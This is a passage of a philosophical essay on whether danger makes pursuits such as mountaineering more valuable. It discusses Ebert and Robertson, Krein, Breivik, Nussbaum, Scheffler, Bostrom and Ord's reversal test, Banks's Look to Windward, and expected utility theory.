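Suppose a strong chess player beats a stranger in a game with nothing at stake. A year later, captors make her play another stranger and threaten to kill her if she loses. By coincidence, he makes the same moves as the first. She has forgotten the earlier game, but she finds the same replies and wins again. If only the difficulty of the chess counts, the two wins are equally good, yet the second can seem to count for more.

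Hurka can partly agree that a win is more valuable when the player's life is at stake. He thinks that when two activities are equally difficult, one that produces a great good or prevents a great evil is more valuable in itself. He gives this as a reason to admire Nelson Mandela more than the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A win that saves the player's life therefore has value that an equally difficult win with nothing at stake lacks. But her win would have the same additional value if she were perfectly safe and won the same game to save a stranger.

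This explanation works less well for dangers that people choose. The captive had to win to survive, but a climber who comes home safely would also have been alive if she had never left. Few people would admire a man for putting out a kitchen fire that he had started in order to put it out.

The threat may also make the second win worse in one respect. Hurka thinks that part of the value of playing a game comes from loving its difficulty, and a captive may care only about surviving. She would be like the professional golfer in his example, who follows all the rules but plays purely for money. If Tasioulas is right that play is the main good in games, a game that someone plays to avoid execution may have very little of that good.

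Another reply is that the second game was harder. The positions on the board were the same, but the player also had to master her terror to think clearly. On Bradford's account, the game was more difficult if it took more effort. On von Kriegstein's, it was more difficult if people in general would have been less likely to win it under that threat, so if six in ten comparable players would win the first game but only four in ten would win the second, the second win is the greater achievement.

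This reply makes danger valuable only as a source of fear. A player who doesn't frighten easily would gain little from the threat, while someone terrified of heights could gain just as much by playing with nothing at stake on a glass floor above a long drop.

The same reply explains why a climber might turn down the net she knows about. She would probably be less afraid if she knew it would catch her, so she would have less fear to master and the climb would be a smaller achievement. If the drop frightened her just as much with the net there, she would lose nothing by having it.

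But the reply gives her no reason to turn down the hidden net. She is just as frightened and just as likely to fall with the net as without it, so the net doesn't make the climb less difficult, whether difficulty means effort or a low chance of success. Likewise, the second chess game would be no easier if the captors had secretly decided to release the player whatever the result.

The climber's grip kept her from falling in both climbs, with the net and without it. She may answer that her skill kept her alive only above bare ground, because the net would have saved her anyway. But a surgeon who saves a patient has still saved him even if a colleague in the next room could have done it. If the climber still thinks the climb without a net is worth more because nothing else would have saved her, she wants danger as well as a real win.

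## The view that danger is part of what makes some pursuits good

The mountaineer Reinhold Messner says in Alpinist's *Between Safety and Boldness* that traditional mountaineering is "only an art because death is a possibility". He thinks indoor climbing is great, but a different activity.

Someone who agrees with Messner might think danger has constitutive value, meaning that it is part of what makes a climb good. Or she might think it has final value, meaning that it is worth having regardless of what comes with it. The philosophers Ebert and Robertson, who both climb, defend a version of the first view.

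### Despite the risks, or because of them

Mountaineers can reduce dangers such as falling ice but can't eliminate them, and they know this when they set out. Critics conclude that the risks make mountaineering unjustifiable. Most philosophers who defend it answer that other goods, such as the courage it teaches, outweigh the risks. Ebert and Robertson instead think the risks can be part of what justifies it.

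These defences differ on whether a climb would lose anything good if someone could make the mountain perfectly safe and change nothing else. If the risks are only a drawback, the climb would simply be better. If Ebert and Robertson are right, it would lose part of what made it good, though the lives saved might more than make up for that.

Ebert and Robertson say that risk-taking is valuable mainly when a climber takes and overcomes the risk competently. Her evidence about the route and her own abilities must support her belief that the risk is acceptable, and she must then climb with enough skill. A tourist who crosses an avalanche slope in trainers and survives has come through a risk only by luck. Even a competent climber can have an accident, because good evidence can mislead her.

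They then connect competent risk-taking with things that almost everyone values, such as adventure and great skill. Some of these are experiences, such as the intense focus and vivid awareness of themselves and their surroundings that climbers describe. Climbers also feel effective, because they set themselves a hard task and find that they can do it. Someone who thinks climbing is justified despite its risks could accept all this, since a risk can lead to good things without being part of them, as a long queue can lead to a good meal.

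Crucially, they claim that risk is part of these goods, not only a way of getting them. Without any risk, they argue, the activity would not really be mountaineering, and the experiences would not be experiences of mountaineering. The value of climbing depends partly on the character of those experiences, so it depends partly on the risk.

Even if a safe climb doesn't count as mountaineering by definition, that doesn't show that danger makes climbing good. In *Special Issue*, a call for papers from the International Association for the Philosophy of Sport, Patrick Findler defines dangerous sports as those in which a risk of serious injury or death is "intrinsic and thus unavoidable". Boxing fits that definition, but few boxers think the chance of brain damage makes a bout better. Ebert and Robertson's argument therefore depends on what they say about the climber's experiences.

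### What Ebert and Robertson do not claim

Ebert and Robertson don't claim that taking risks is good in all circumstances, and they take no position on whether competent risk-taking always is. They also don't claim that competent risk-taking is intrinsically valuable, if that means valuable apart from its relation to anything else. They allow that risk might also have final value, but they don't think this would explain what is most important about it.

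Ebert and Robertson's claim is much weaker than the claim that risk has final value, or is good for its own sake. If it were, even playing the lottery would have some value, and a climber would have some reason to prefer the more dangerous of two otherwise equal routes. Ebert and Robertson can dismiss the lottery because it calls for no competence. On their view, the climber may have no reason to prefer the more dangerous route, just as a cook who salts a soup has no reason to keep adding salt. They can therefore explain why climbers who value danger still take precautions such as checking their knots.

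Ebert and Robertson's argument also doesn't require a risk of permanent loss. They have in mind the risk of injury or death that remains after a climber has taken care, and a risk of injury might be enough. A climber who would break her leg and miss a season if she fell is in danger and needs skill to avoid getting hurt. Messner would presumably want more than that, but Ebert and Robertson give no reason why the danger has to include death.

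### Krein's objection

Kevin Krein defended the opposing view in "Nature and Risk in Adventure Sports" (2007). As Ebert and Robertson report it, he thinks mountaineering is valuable because it offers contact with nature, a chance to challenge oneself, freedom from some of society's rules, and experiences such as exhilaration. A climber may have to take risks to get these goods, but they can all be described without mentioning risk, and the risk is valuable only as a means to them. If climbers wanted the thrill of danger, Krein argues, they could get it much more easily by driving fast or playing Russian roulette.

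This is a good argument against the view that climbers want only danger or only a thrill. It is less effective against the view that danger is one of several things they want, because climbers could want danger as part of climbing even if danger alone is easier to get elsewhere.

Ebert and Robertson reply that climbing gives a kind of exhilaration that other activities can't replicate. It comes from things like being alone on a big mountain face and enduring hardship for a long time. They mention the French climber Louis Lachenal, who could no longer climb seriously after getting frostbite on the first ascent of Annapurna. He tried dangerous driving as a substitute, but according to his friend Lionel Terray, it did not work.

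Lachenal's story supports Krein at least as much as it supports Ebert and Robertson. He could get danger from driving a car, but it was not enough. He may have missed the mountains, or the use of his skill. The other items on Ebert and Robertson's list don't isolate danger either, since loneliness and hardship can make an experience distinctive without it. To find out what danger contributes, one would have to change only the danger and keep the rock and the moves the same.

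In *The role of risk in nature sports*, Breivik (2024) imagines someone climbing one hard route in three ways. With a rope from above, she can enjoy the moves without risk. If she leads the route, placing her own protection as she goes, she risks a fall and her body is more tense. If she climbs it without protection, a fall means death, and fear and joy blend into a "bittersweet" state. She feels this during the climb, so it is not just relief at having survived. Breivik concludes that risk can be positive because people cannot reach some states of body and mind without it.

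His comparison supports Ebert and Robertson more than Lachenal's example does, because the rock stays the same. But the climber always knows how well protected she is, so her belief that she is in danger grows with the danger. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the danger itself makes any difference.

### Actual danger and believed danger

A climber who doesn't know about the hidden net below experiences all of the bittersweet state Breivik describes, without the danger of dying. So Ebert and Robertson have so far shown at most that believing in the danger is part of what makes climbing good.

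They seem to want more than this. They say that value lies in the experience that comes from "actually taking and overcoming risks", not just in the experience itself. The climb above the hidden net does not meet that standard. However, they do not argue separately for this remark, and anyone who thinks that only the feeling counts would reject it.

They could argue that real danger makes the climber's feeling true. Part of what she feels is that her own grip is keeping her alive. She is right about that above bare ground, but mistaken above the hidden net, because she would live if she let go. People often want their experiences to be true. A man who enjoys his colleagues' respect would not want them to be pretending, even if he never found out. If the climber feels the same way about her fear, she has a reason to want the danger to be real. The known net would give her true beliefs but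 take away much of the feeling, so only the unprotected climb gives her both.

On this argument, danger has constitutive value but not final value. The argument also explains why danger that nobody notices adds nothing. If a woman drives home over a bridge that is close to collapse and never finds out, she has survived real danger, but her drive was no better for it.

It is less clear how much the truth matters in the climber's case. The man with insincere colleagues is wrong about something that happens to him every day. The climber above the hidden net is right about the rock, her strength and her success, and wrong only about what would have happened if she had fallen. She is more like a man who sprints for what he believes is the last train home and catches it, when another was due twenty minutes later. Few people would say that the later train greatly diminishes his triumph.

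Ebert and Robertson might also appeal to self-sufficiency, which they discussed in an earlier essay. Schmid reports in *Climbing*, a 2010 essay collection, that they argued a climb is a greater achievement the less the climber depends on other people or technology. Their main example was Hermann Buhl's solo ascent of Nanga Parbat in 1953. But the hidden net does not help a climber who never falls, so she can object to it on these grounds only if she also wants no help to be available.

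### Russell on testing the whole self

J. S. Russell gives danger a larger role in "The Value of Dangerous Sport" (2005). He thinks dangerous sport can be more satisfying than safe activities, which can seem "vaguely anemic" by comparison. Dangerous sport challenges a person's judgement, choice, body, will, emotions and ingenuity together, at the limits of what she can bear. People do not really know their limits until they have faced such a challenge, and meeting it is a way of affirming themselves.

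Safe activities can test most of these abilities. Chess tests judgement, and a marathon tests the body and the will. Danger adds the decision of whether to trust oneself enough to risk one's life. A climber faces that decision below a difficult move, whereas a tennis player who attempts a shot beyond her ability loses only the point.

A climber who doesn't know there is a net below her makes the same decision, with the same beliefs, as one who has no net, so the climb tests her judgement and nerve just as severely. Russell could reply that she has not really staked anything. A gambler who bets play money, thinking it is real, shows as much confidence as one who bets his savings, but only the second could lose his savings. This is a real difference, but Russell would still have to explain why staking one's life is good, and not just a sign of confidence that one could show without it.

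Howe (2008), in *Remote Sport*, disagrees with the emphasis on self-affirmation. She writes about sports done in wild places, far from help, where breaking a leg has much worse consequences than on a football pitch. She thinks the risk is valuable because people learn about themselves from it. She also thinks it can heighten some experiences but is not necessary. Formula One racing is extremely risky too, she points out, so risk alone can't be what people gain by going into the wild.

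If Howe is right that dangerous pursuits are good because they give self-knowledge, a net the climber doesn't know about takes away very little of that good. She still finds out whether she can hold on and stay calm when she thinks her life depends on it, and she would learn no more about either without the net.

Some teachers have nevertheless insisted on real danger. Outward Bound runs wilderness courses for young people. In 1974 the philosopher and mountaineer Willi Unsoeld said that when parents asked it to guarantee their son's safety, it answered that it could guarantee only "the genuine chance of his death" (quoted in Cline, *Re-examining the Risk Paradox*). But a school that could keep its pupils safe while convincing them that they were in danger would teach them just as much about themselves. The pupils would probably find out before long, so a school may need real danger in practice,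 but only as a means to the lesson.

### Danger for its own sake

According to Schmid's summary, the philosopher and mountaineer Heidi Howkins Lockwood concludes that it is not acceptable to take extreme risks simply for the risk itself, although her contribution to the 2010 collection is titled "Jokers on the Mountain: In Defense of Gratuitous Risk". She asks why people accept the risks that astronauts take but disapprove of equally dangerous climbing. They might object that climbers can need costly or dangerous rescues, or that climbers ignore the effect of their deaths on family and friends. She argues that neither objection justifies the difference in attitude.

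Breivik comes closer to valuing danger for its own sake. He says that risk may have value in itself, and reports a Norwegian friend's opinion that risky sports would lose their character and respectability if nobody died in them. Breivik himself thinks a real possibility of death is enough.

Breivik borrows an account of value from Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), in which something is more valuable the more variety it brings into a unified whole. He argues that climbing without ropes is a more unified performance because the equipment is not an essential part of the climb, and that risk makes the performance more complex because the climber has to cope with an additional source of stress. But neither effect depends on actual danger. If there were a net hidden below her, a climber without ropes would still have no equipment interrupting her climb, and she would still feel the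 stress as long as she believed she could die.

Breivik also thinks climbers want only certain dangers. They may choose a more exposed route, but they do not want an old rope that could snap. He adds that skill must matter more than chance, which is why so few people will play Russian roulette. If danger were good for its own sake, the old rope would have some appeal too. His distinction makes better sense if danger is valuable only when combined with the skill a climber uses to deal with it.

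### Whether the value of danger answers the charge of recklessness

Ebert and Robertson think their account undermines the claim that the risks make mountaineering unjustified, because they find it hard to see how something that gives mountaineering its value could also make it unjustified. But one feature can do both. Alcohol gives whisky part of its character, and it is also the reason a driver shouldn't drink it. Even if danger is part of what makes a climb good, it may do more harm than good overall.

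They also ask why mountaineering could never be justified if the climber is competent and her climb expresses important human values. The question is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks no climb is ever justified, but it doesn't help a climber decide whether a particular climb is worth the risk.

Competence reduces a climber's risk but does not eliminate it. Breivik cites a study of accidents in Grand Teton National Park in the 1970s. Climbers' mistakes or lack of skill caused about three quarters of them, and avalanches, loose rock and other chance events caused the rest. A climber who survives a chance event by luck has not overcome it through competence, so these dangers are more like the lottery than a hard move.

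The size of the risk also depends on how one measures it. Ebert and Robertson report that about 6.3 climbers die for every million hours of exposure on Denali in Alaska, compared with about 1.5 competitors in marathons, so Denali is about four times as dangerous per hour. But if every hour of a three-week expedition counts as exposure, about 3 in 1,000 climbers die, compared with about 6 in a million people who run a four-hour marathon, which makes Denali about 500 times as dangerous per outing.

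Most people who call climbers reckless are probably not thinking about such figures. In *Gratuitous risk*, Ebert, Durbach and Field (2024) asked 2,060 people in the United Kingdom to read about someone planning a day of sport. Each description included the death rate, and respondents rated how dangerous and how reckless the outing was on a nine-point scale. They rated rock climbing, ski touring and surfing as more reckless than golf or running, even when the death rate was the same.

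When the researchers raised the stated death rate from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 1,600, the average recklessness rating rose surprisingly little, from 3.36 to 3.65, a change small enough to be due to chance. When they instead described the athlete as having dependants, the rating rose to about 4, although people did not think the sport was any more dangerous. Ratings fell when the athlete was raising money for charity. The athlete's competence had no significant effect, which counts against a defence of climbing that relies on competence.

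Ebert and colleagues suggest that people may use "reckless" to judge someone's motives and character. Similarly, in criminal law, whether a risk was justified depends on society's standards and not only on the defendant's own. If people do use the word this way, a climber they call reckless has to persuade them that she has a good reason to take the risk, not that her sport is safer than they think.

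She may find this difficult because few of them have climbed. Ebert and colleagues discuss the possibility that people can't properly value some experiences until they have had them. They also mention an earlier study, *Expert and lay judgements of danger and recklessness in adventure sports* (Ebert and Durbach, 2022), in which 362 experienced skiers gave lower ratings for danger and recklessness than 2,080 laypeople did. The skiers may understand something that the laypeople don't, but people who already thought such sports were worth the risk were also more likely to take them up.

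### The interests of those left behind

Climbing experience does not necessarily teach people what their deaths would do to others. *A Climber's Meditations on Risk and Death on the Mountain* (Adventure Journal, 2019), written by a 34-year-old, describes at least six close calls on climbs during the writer's twenties. At the time, the writer thought some climbs were worth dying for, and felt mature enough to judge which ones and to understand how such a death might affect other people.

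In the earlier calculation, *d*, the value that danger adds to a completed climb, had to be greater than *L*/199, where *L* is the climber's own loss if she dies. But her death would also harm her family and friends. If we call that harm *M* and count their interests equally with hers, *d* must be greater than (*L* + *M*)/199. If her death would be as bad for them in total as it would be for her, danger has to add twice as much value to justify the same climb.

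The sum leaves out the complaint of the climber's family that she gets the value of the danger while they suffer much of the harm if she dies. A child may be too young to agree to this, and would not share in the exhilaration anyway.

Russell cannot easily answer that sport has its own values, which override those of family life. *On the connection between sport and morality* challenges his position by examining what he wrote about play and dangerous sport. According to the paper, he believes that the moral principles of sport are extensions of ordinary morality. If he is right, a parent's obligations still apply while climbing a mountain.

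A family's interests are also affected only by the actual danger. How frightened a climber feels makes no difference to her child as long as she comes home. The hidden net would keep the child from losing her mother in a fall without changing the mother's experience of the climb. A mother who still preferred to have no net would have to think that being right that a fall would kill her was worth a one in two hundred chance that her child would grow up without her.

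## The view that things matter because they can be lost for good

On this view, a good life has to contain things that a person could lose for good. The claim is about a whole life more than any single thrill. A mother who never takes physical risks still lives with the possibility that she will lose her child, her marriage or her own life. Defenders think her courage, devotion and choices would have no point without that possibility.

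The simplest version of this view, that things are valuable because people can lose them, seems backwards. The only photograph of someone's dead mother is precious because of who is in it, and that is why burning it would be terrible. If its owner sealed it in fireproof glass, she would worry about it less, but it would be just as precious.

A more plausible version of this view is about how people treat the things they value. It is hard to see what it would mean to guard the photograph if nothing could damage it, or why sitting up all night with a sick friend would show devotion if the friend could come to no harm.

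### Nussbaum on courage

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes a detailed case for this version in *Mortal Immortals*, a chapter of her book *The Therapy of Desire*. She develops an argument she finds in the Roman poet Lucretius, who compared life to a banquet with a natural and appropriate end. Nussbaum argues that human values took shape within lives that end, so removing every limit would bring about "the death of value as we know it" rather than preserve those values forever.

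She supports this by going through the virtues. Courage is a way of acting in the face of death, so Homer's gods, who cannot die, cannot have the courage of Achilles. Moderation means managing one's appetites when some excesses can cause illness and eventually death. Justice and generosity involve sharing out things people need to stay alive, such as food. Nussbaum thinks that if children did not need parents to survive, human relationships would become more optional and playful, like those of the gods. She adds that people pursue many activities so intensely because they know they cannot repeat them indefinitely.

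In *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer (1999) replies that someone who could never die would still have plenty to fear. She could show courage when facing horrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from people she loves. Her children would need her to protect them from physical and psychological damage. She would have reason to work at her marriage, because the pain of a separation could last indefinitely. Fischer also argues that an immortal philosopher would still find it hard to publish in a leading journal, and that her colleagues could question why she had published only one paper there in such a long life.

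Fischer claims only that the values of immortal people might be recognisably like ours, and he says it isn't clear what to think about these matters. He seems to be right about courage, at least, and his answer is consistent with Nussbaum's own earlier book, *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986). She wrote there that "There is no courage without the risk of death or of serious damage" (quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*). If the risk of serious damage is enough, immortal people could still be courageous, provided they had something to lose.

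In the same passage, she finds a beauty in the willingness to love someone even though love is unstable, and says a completely trustworthy love lacks that beauty. But this willingness depends on what the lover believes. A man who wrongly thinks his wife might leave him, and loves her wholeheartedly anyway, shows as much willingness as a man whose wife really might leave. The hidden net raises the same difficulty for people who value danger in climbing.

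Nussbaum could answer that facts can matter to people who never learn of them. An example from Fischer would support this answer. A woman dies in an accident while trekking in the Himalayas, and five minutes later her parent dies of a heart attack in the United States without having heard. Fischer thinks the daughter's death harmed the parent during those five minutes. If so, a permanent loss can be bad for someone who never feels it, but it doesn't follow that the possibility of such a loss is good for anyone.

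Even if some virtues need the possibility of death, a world without that possibility might still be better. If ships never sank, nobody could show the courage of a lifeboat crew, yet nobody would sink a ship to give a crew the opportunity. Nussbaum has to show that immortal people would lose more than they gained, not only that they would lose something.

### Scheffler on lives with a time limit

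The philosopher Samuel Scheffler examined how death affects what people value in his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012). According to ArtsJournal's *So You Think Immortality Would Be Grand, Do You?*, he holds that the wish to live forever may not even be coherent. People are born, pass through the stages of life and die, and this time limit shapes everything they do, so an endless life would not just be more of the life they have now.

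Ideas such as danger and priority seem to depend partly on the same limit. In a crowded emergency department, a doctor sees a patient with a heart attack before one with a sprained wrist because the first could die while waiting. If neither could die and everyone had unlimited time, the order would matter much less. It would still matter somewhat, as Fischer could point out, because a heart attack hurts more than a sprain.

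In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler argues that people could not stay confident that what they do is worthwhile if they never died. He also thinks it is reasonable to fear death. These claims are compatible, because people can reasonably fear something that the life they value depends on. So his view gives nobody a reason to be careless with their life.

He adds that people's confidence depends far more on others outliving them than on their own survival. A woman who plants an avenue of oaks will not live to see them full-grown, but she expects somebody to walk under them. If she learned that everyone would die within a year, planting them would seem pointless. Her work has a point because something will last, and the possibility of losing everything would only weaken that point.

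### Dying some day, dying today and losing other things

Arguments of this kind often treat three things as one: the certainty of dying some day, the danger of dying today, and the permanence of some lesser losses. Writing for the IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, the philosopher John Danaher contrasts ordinary human life with a life in which people exist forever and cannot die. Such a life lacks both the certainty and the danger of death, so the contrast cannot show which of them matters.

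Three imaginary women illustrate the difference between certain death, the risk of death and other permanent losses. Anna will die on her eightieth birthday, and nothing can kill her before then. Beth does not age, but an accident could kill her. Her chance of a fatal accident is 1 per cent this year and halves every year after that, so her total risk never exceeds 2 per cent and she will probably live forever. Clara cannot die, but she can betray a friend or miss her daughter's childhood, and she can never undo either.

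Beth's risk of dying has to keep shrinking, because even a small constant risk makes death practically certain eventually. If her risk were one in a thousand each year, she would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, but only about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand.

The table shows whether each woman's life contains what is important according to each argument. One of the arguments is by the philosopher Bernard Williams, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Williams thought that dying too early is a misfortune, but that it is good we are not immortal, because nobody could remain the same person and stay meaningfully attached to life forever.

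| What the argument says is important | Anna | Beth | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risking one's life bravely (Nussbaum) | No | Yes | No |
| Being unable to repeat activities indefinitely (Nussbaum) | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Stages of life and a time limit (Scheffler) | Yes | No | No |
| Not outliving one's attachment to life (Williams) | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Facing pain, separation and failure (Fischer) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

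Most of the arguments for a limited life favour Anna, who is never in danger of dying early. She has to choose how to spend eighty years, and she passes through every stage of life. Williams's argument even counts against danger, since Anna can't suffer the misfortune of an early death. But she misses some of what Nussbaum describes, because she could not risk her life to pull a stranger from a river. She could still risk a crippling injury, and she could face her eightieth birthday bravely.

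A net would reduce only the climber's danger of dying today. She would still die some day, and she could still betray a friend. Scheffler's and Williams's arguments therefore give her no reason to refuse the net. They give her some reason to want it, because if she fell to her death at thirty, she would lose most of the stages that are supposed to give her life its shape.

A choice can involve permanent loss without risk. Someone who spends her twenties training as a surgeon can't also spend them as a dancer, and she knows when she chooses that she will lose those years of dancing. If giving things up makes a choice serious, a loss she is sure of can do that, and she doesn't need to endanger what she has chosen.

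Clara could become a dancer later, so she would give up less by her choice. Her case is also harder for Fischer than it first appears, because many of the troubles he describes can be repaired. A philosopher can submit another paper, and Fischer allows that an immortal couple might eventually be reconciled. With unlimited time, Clara could neglect a friend for a century and make it up to her over the next thousand years. Fischer shows that people can care about things without facing death, but not that caring would be equally serious if they could make good every loss. This gap gives those who think things matter because they can be lost for good their best case.

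### Going without a backup in Look to Windward

Iain M. Banks's science fiction novel *Look to Windward* (2000) depicts people who can recover even from death. They belong to the Culture, an almost completely safe and comfortable society, and live on a huge artificial world called Masaq'. *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), a review of the novel, describes them rafting on a river of lava. The machine intelligence that runs Masaq' could instantly move them out of danger. They can also store a copy of their personality, which will wake up in a new body if they die.

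Some people in the Culture choose not to have a backup copy of themselves. Two visitors, Ziller and Kabe, repeatedly discuss whether seeking out danger with a backup is cheating, or whether risking a needless death without one is wasteful and childish.

A net below a climber prevents death, whereas a backup leaves the rafter just as likely to burn but makes her death reversible. Suppose two rafters run the same river with the same chance of a fatal accident, but only one has a backup. Someone who values danger in general could be satisfied with either trip. Only someone who wants to risk a permanent loss has a reason to insist on going without the backup.

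But the rafter would know about her backup, and would probably be less frightened. A secret backup, like the hidden net, would not change her fear. If she came home unhurt, she could explain what the secret backup had taken from her only by saying that risking a death nobody could reverse matters in itself.

She may also doubt that the copy would be her. If the person who wakes up in the new body is only someone very like her, the backup doesn't protect her. Declining it then adds nothing to her own danger, and takes away the only comfort her friends would have if she died. So declining a backup makes sense as a way of risking everything only if she believes it would have saved her.

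The novel also has a character, Quilan, who has suffered the loss that these rafters are willing to risk. He is a soldier from another species that can store personalities, but his wife died in a war too suddenly for anyone to record hers, and he grieves so badly that he wants to die. He would surely have been grateful for a recording, and having one would not have made their marriage matter less to him.

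The review also links the rafting to the war. It suggests that the Culture's citizens interfere in other societies for much the same reason that they enjoy extreme sports, to give their lives flavour and a hint of danger. Their interference in Quilan's society led to the war, in which five billion people died. If safe people need permanent loss to make their lives meaningful, other people may end up suffering that loss.

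### Whether more risk would be better still

If some risk of permanent loss is good, would more be better? Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a general test for status quo bias that uses such questions. When someone thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction, they ask her whether changing it in the other would also be bad. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. Most quantities can take many values, and only a few of those can be better than their neighbours, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of them.

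Someone who says that life is becoming too safe is consistent if she would welcome more fatal car crashes and house fires. If she wouldn't, she needs a reason to think that today's level of danger is about right.

Bostrom and Ord discuss several possible reasons for keeping a quantity at its present level. One is that evolution may have adapted people to that level, as it has probably adapted the size of the heart to the size of the body. But early humans faced much more danger than most people do now, so this would be an argument for returning to their level of danger, not for keeping ours. Evolution also favours whatever helps people to reproduce, which may not be what makes their lives go well. Another reason is that change can be disruptive. If people lived much longer, they might have to rearrange careers, pensions and inheritance, but they would only have to do so once to gain a lasting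 benefit.

Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal test, takes account of such drawbacks. They apply it to human intelligence and to the length of healthy life, and it works for danger too. Suppose that everyone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in an accident each year. A pollutant then slows people's reactions and raises the chance to 2 in 1,000. Doctors find a treatment that permanently halves the chance, back to 1 in 1,000. Nearly everyone would want the treatment. Years later, the pollutant disappears, and the chance is about to fall to 1 in 2,000. Hardly anyone would want to put new hazards on the roads to stop it from falling. If that is right, there is a strong case that the treatment would have been good even without the pollutant.

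A defender of permanent loss can accept all this. She may think that the world is too dangerous now but that some danger is still better than none. Bostrom and Ord admit that their first test is less decisive about very large changes, and removing all of today's risks would be such a change.

But she then has to say how much risk is enough. If loss only has to be possible, a one-in-a-trillion chance would be enough, and people could keep everything she values while making life almost perfectly safe. But nobody needs courage to face a risk that small, and it wouldn't make people cherish their friends more. If courage and devotion make risk worthwhile, the amount of risk must matter, and she has to explain why the double reversal test goes wrong before the risk becomes negligible.

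Bostrom and Ord raise a similar objection to a worry about longer lives. In *Beyond Therapy*, a report on using medicine to improve healthy people, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried that a much longer life might be worth less because its end would be out of sight. It wondered whether longevity had already increased too far, but said it would not favour reversing the increase. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse, it should give a convincing argument for the present one.

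Some people do want more permanence in parts of their lives. A man who thinks marriage means more when it is hard to leave might consistently want divorce to be harder. Bostrom and Ord think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass their test in the same way. He opposes the genetic enhancement of children because he values openness to what parents have not chosen, and he seems to think parents should have less influence over their children than they do now. But the man who wants divorce to be harder would probably not want more people to lose their wives in car crashes, because he values a commitment that people can't easily undo, not the chance that an accident will end it.

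## Whether a taste for risk fits the theory of rational choice

The economist Marschak (1950), in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, gave the example of mountain climbers who have no wish to die but enjoy the danger itself. Such a climber might prefer a 95 per cent chance of surviving a climb to either 80 or 100 per cent. Marschak called this irrational. Le Menestrel (2001), in *A Process Approach to the Utility for Gambling*, quotes the example but thinks a climber can rationally be careful and enjoy the thrill of risk at the same time.

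If Marschak is right, a climber who wants danger is making a mistake in reasoning, even if she can explain well what danger adds to a climb.

### Expected utility

Marschak was defending expected utility theory, the standard theory of how a rational person chooses when she can't be sure what will happen. It starts with a number for each possible outcome, called its utility, which measures how strongly she prefers it. The expected utility of an option, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. If the outcomes have utilities u₁, u₂, … uₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the expected utility is

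p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ,

and she should choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose a woman on holiday can go for a walk or take a boat trip. The walk has a utility of 6 for her in any weather, while the boat trip has a utility of 10 in sunshine and 2 in rain. If the chance of sunshine is 70 per cent, the boat trip has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2, or 7.6, so she should take the boat. If the chance is 40 per cent, its expected utility is 5.2, and she should walk.

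In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. She must be able to rank any two options. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. If she ranks B between A and C, she must find some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. And if she prefers A to B, she must also prefer a gamble with A as one of its prizes to the same gamble with B in A's place.

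The condition about gambles between A and C determines what the numbers mean. The walk has a utility of 6, halfway between 2 and 10, because the woman likes it exactly as much as a boat trip with an even chance of sun or rain.

The same condition applies to death. If she prefers £2 to £1, and £1 to dying, there must be some tiny chance of dying that she would accept to get £2 instead of £1. People take such chances when they cross busy roads to save a pound on their shopping. Expected utility theory therefore treats a permanent loss as very bad, but it still lets a small gain outweigh a small enough chance of that loss.

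According to the encyclopedia, the theory also makes faulty predictions about many real choices, but that doesn't settle whether people should follow it. Marschak's complaint is about how the climber should choose, so the mere existence of climbers like her doesn't refute it.

### Taking risks without liking them

Taking a big risk can be rational under expected utility theory. Suppose a woman has £1,000, and the last flight that would get her home to her dying father costs £2,000. A stranger offers to toss a coin for double or nothing. Her first £1,000 has a utility of 10, because it would pay some bills. The second would add 40, because it would get her home. If she keeps her money, she has a utility of 10. If she accepts the bet, she has an even chance of 50 or 0, which is an expected utility of 25, so she should accept.

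Suppose a woman with £1,000 accepts a stranger's offer to toss a fair coin for double or nothing. Economists would call her risk-seeking, because she prefers the toss to keeping a sum equal to its average payout. But she may hate gambling. If a friend offered her another £1,000, she would take it and turn down the toss. She accepts the risk because the second £1,000 is worth more to her than the first, which means her graph of utility against money gets steeper.

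For most people, an extra £1,000 matters less the more they already have, so a curve plotting the value they place on wealth flattens as wealth rises, and they prefer to insure their houses. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed in 1948 that the curve flattens at moderate wealth and steepens at high wealth, which would explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. According to Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker's *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (2004), Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 that such a curve has many unrealistic implications.

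No utility curve for money can explain Pascal's card player, who would rather play than accept all the money he could win that day as a gift. If only money matters to him, he is turning down the top prize for a chance of winning it, and however steep his curve, that chance can't be worth more than the prize itself.

Marschak's climber has the same problem. Let *H* be the utility of coming home, *D* the utility of dying and *s* her chance of survival. The expected utility of the climb is *sH* + (1 − *s*)*D*, which equals *D* + *s*(*H* − *D*). Since she would rather come home than die, the expected utility rises with *s* and is highest when she is certain to survive. Under the theory, she can prefer a 95 per cent chance of survival to an 80 per cent chance, but not to a 100 per cent chance.

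### Caring about the process

Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that their theory left out the value a person might place on gambling itself. They wrote that a "specific utility of gambling" could not "be formulated free of contradiction on this level", and that anyone who had seriously tried to build axioms for it would probably agree.

The theory of rational choice leaves out a taste for risk itself by treating two options as the same whenever their outcomes and probabilities are the same. If a climb and a spin of a wheel both carry a one in two hundred chance of death, and otherwise have the same outcomes, a person who follows the theory must be indifferent between them. She can't prefer the climb because she likes being on a cliff, unless being on a cliff counts as part of the outcome.

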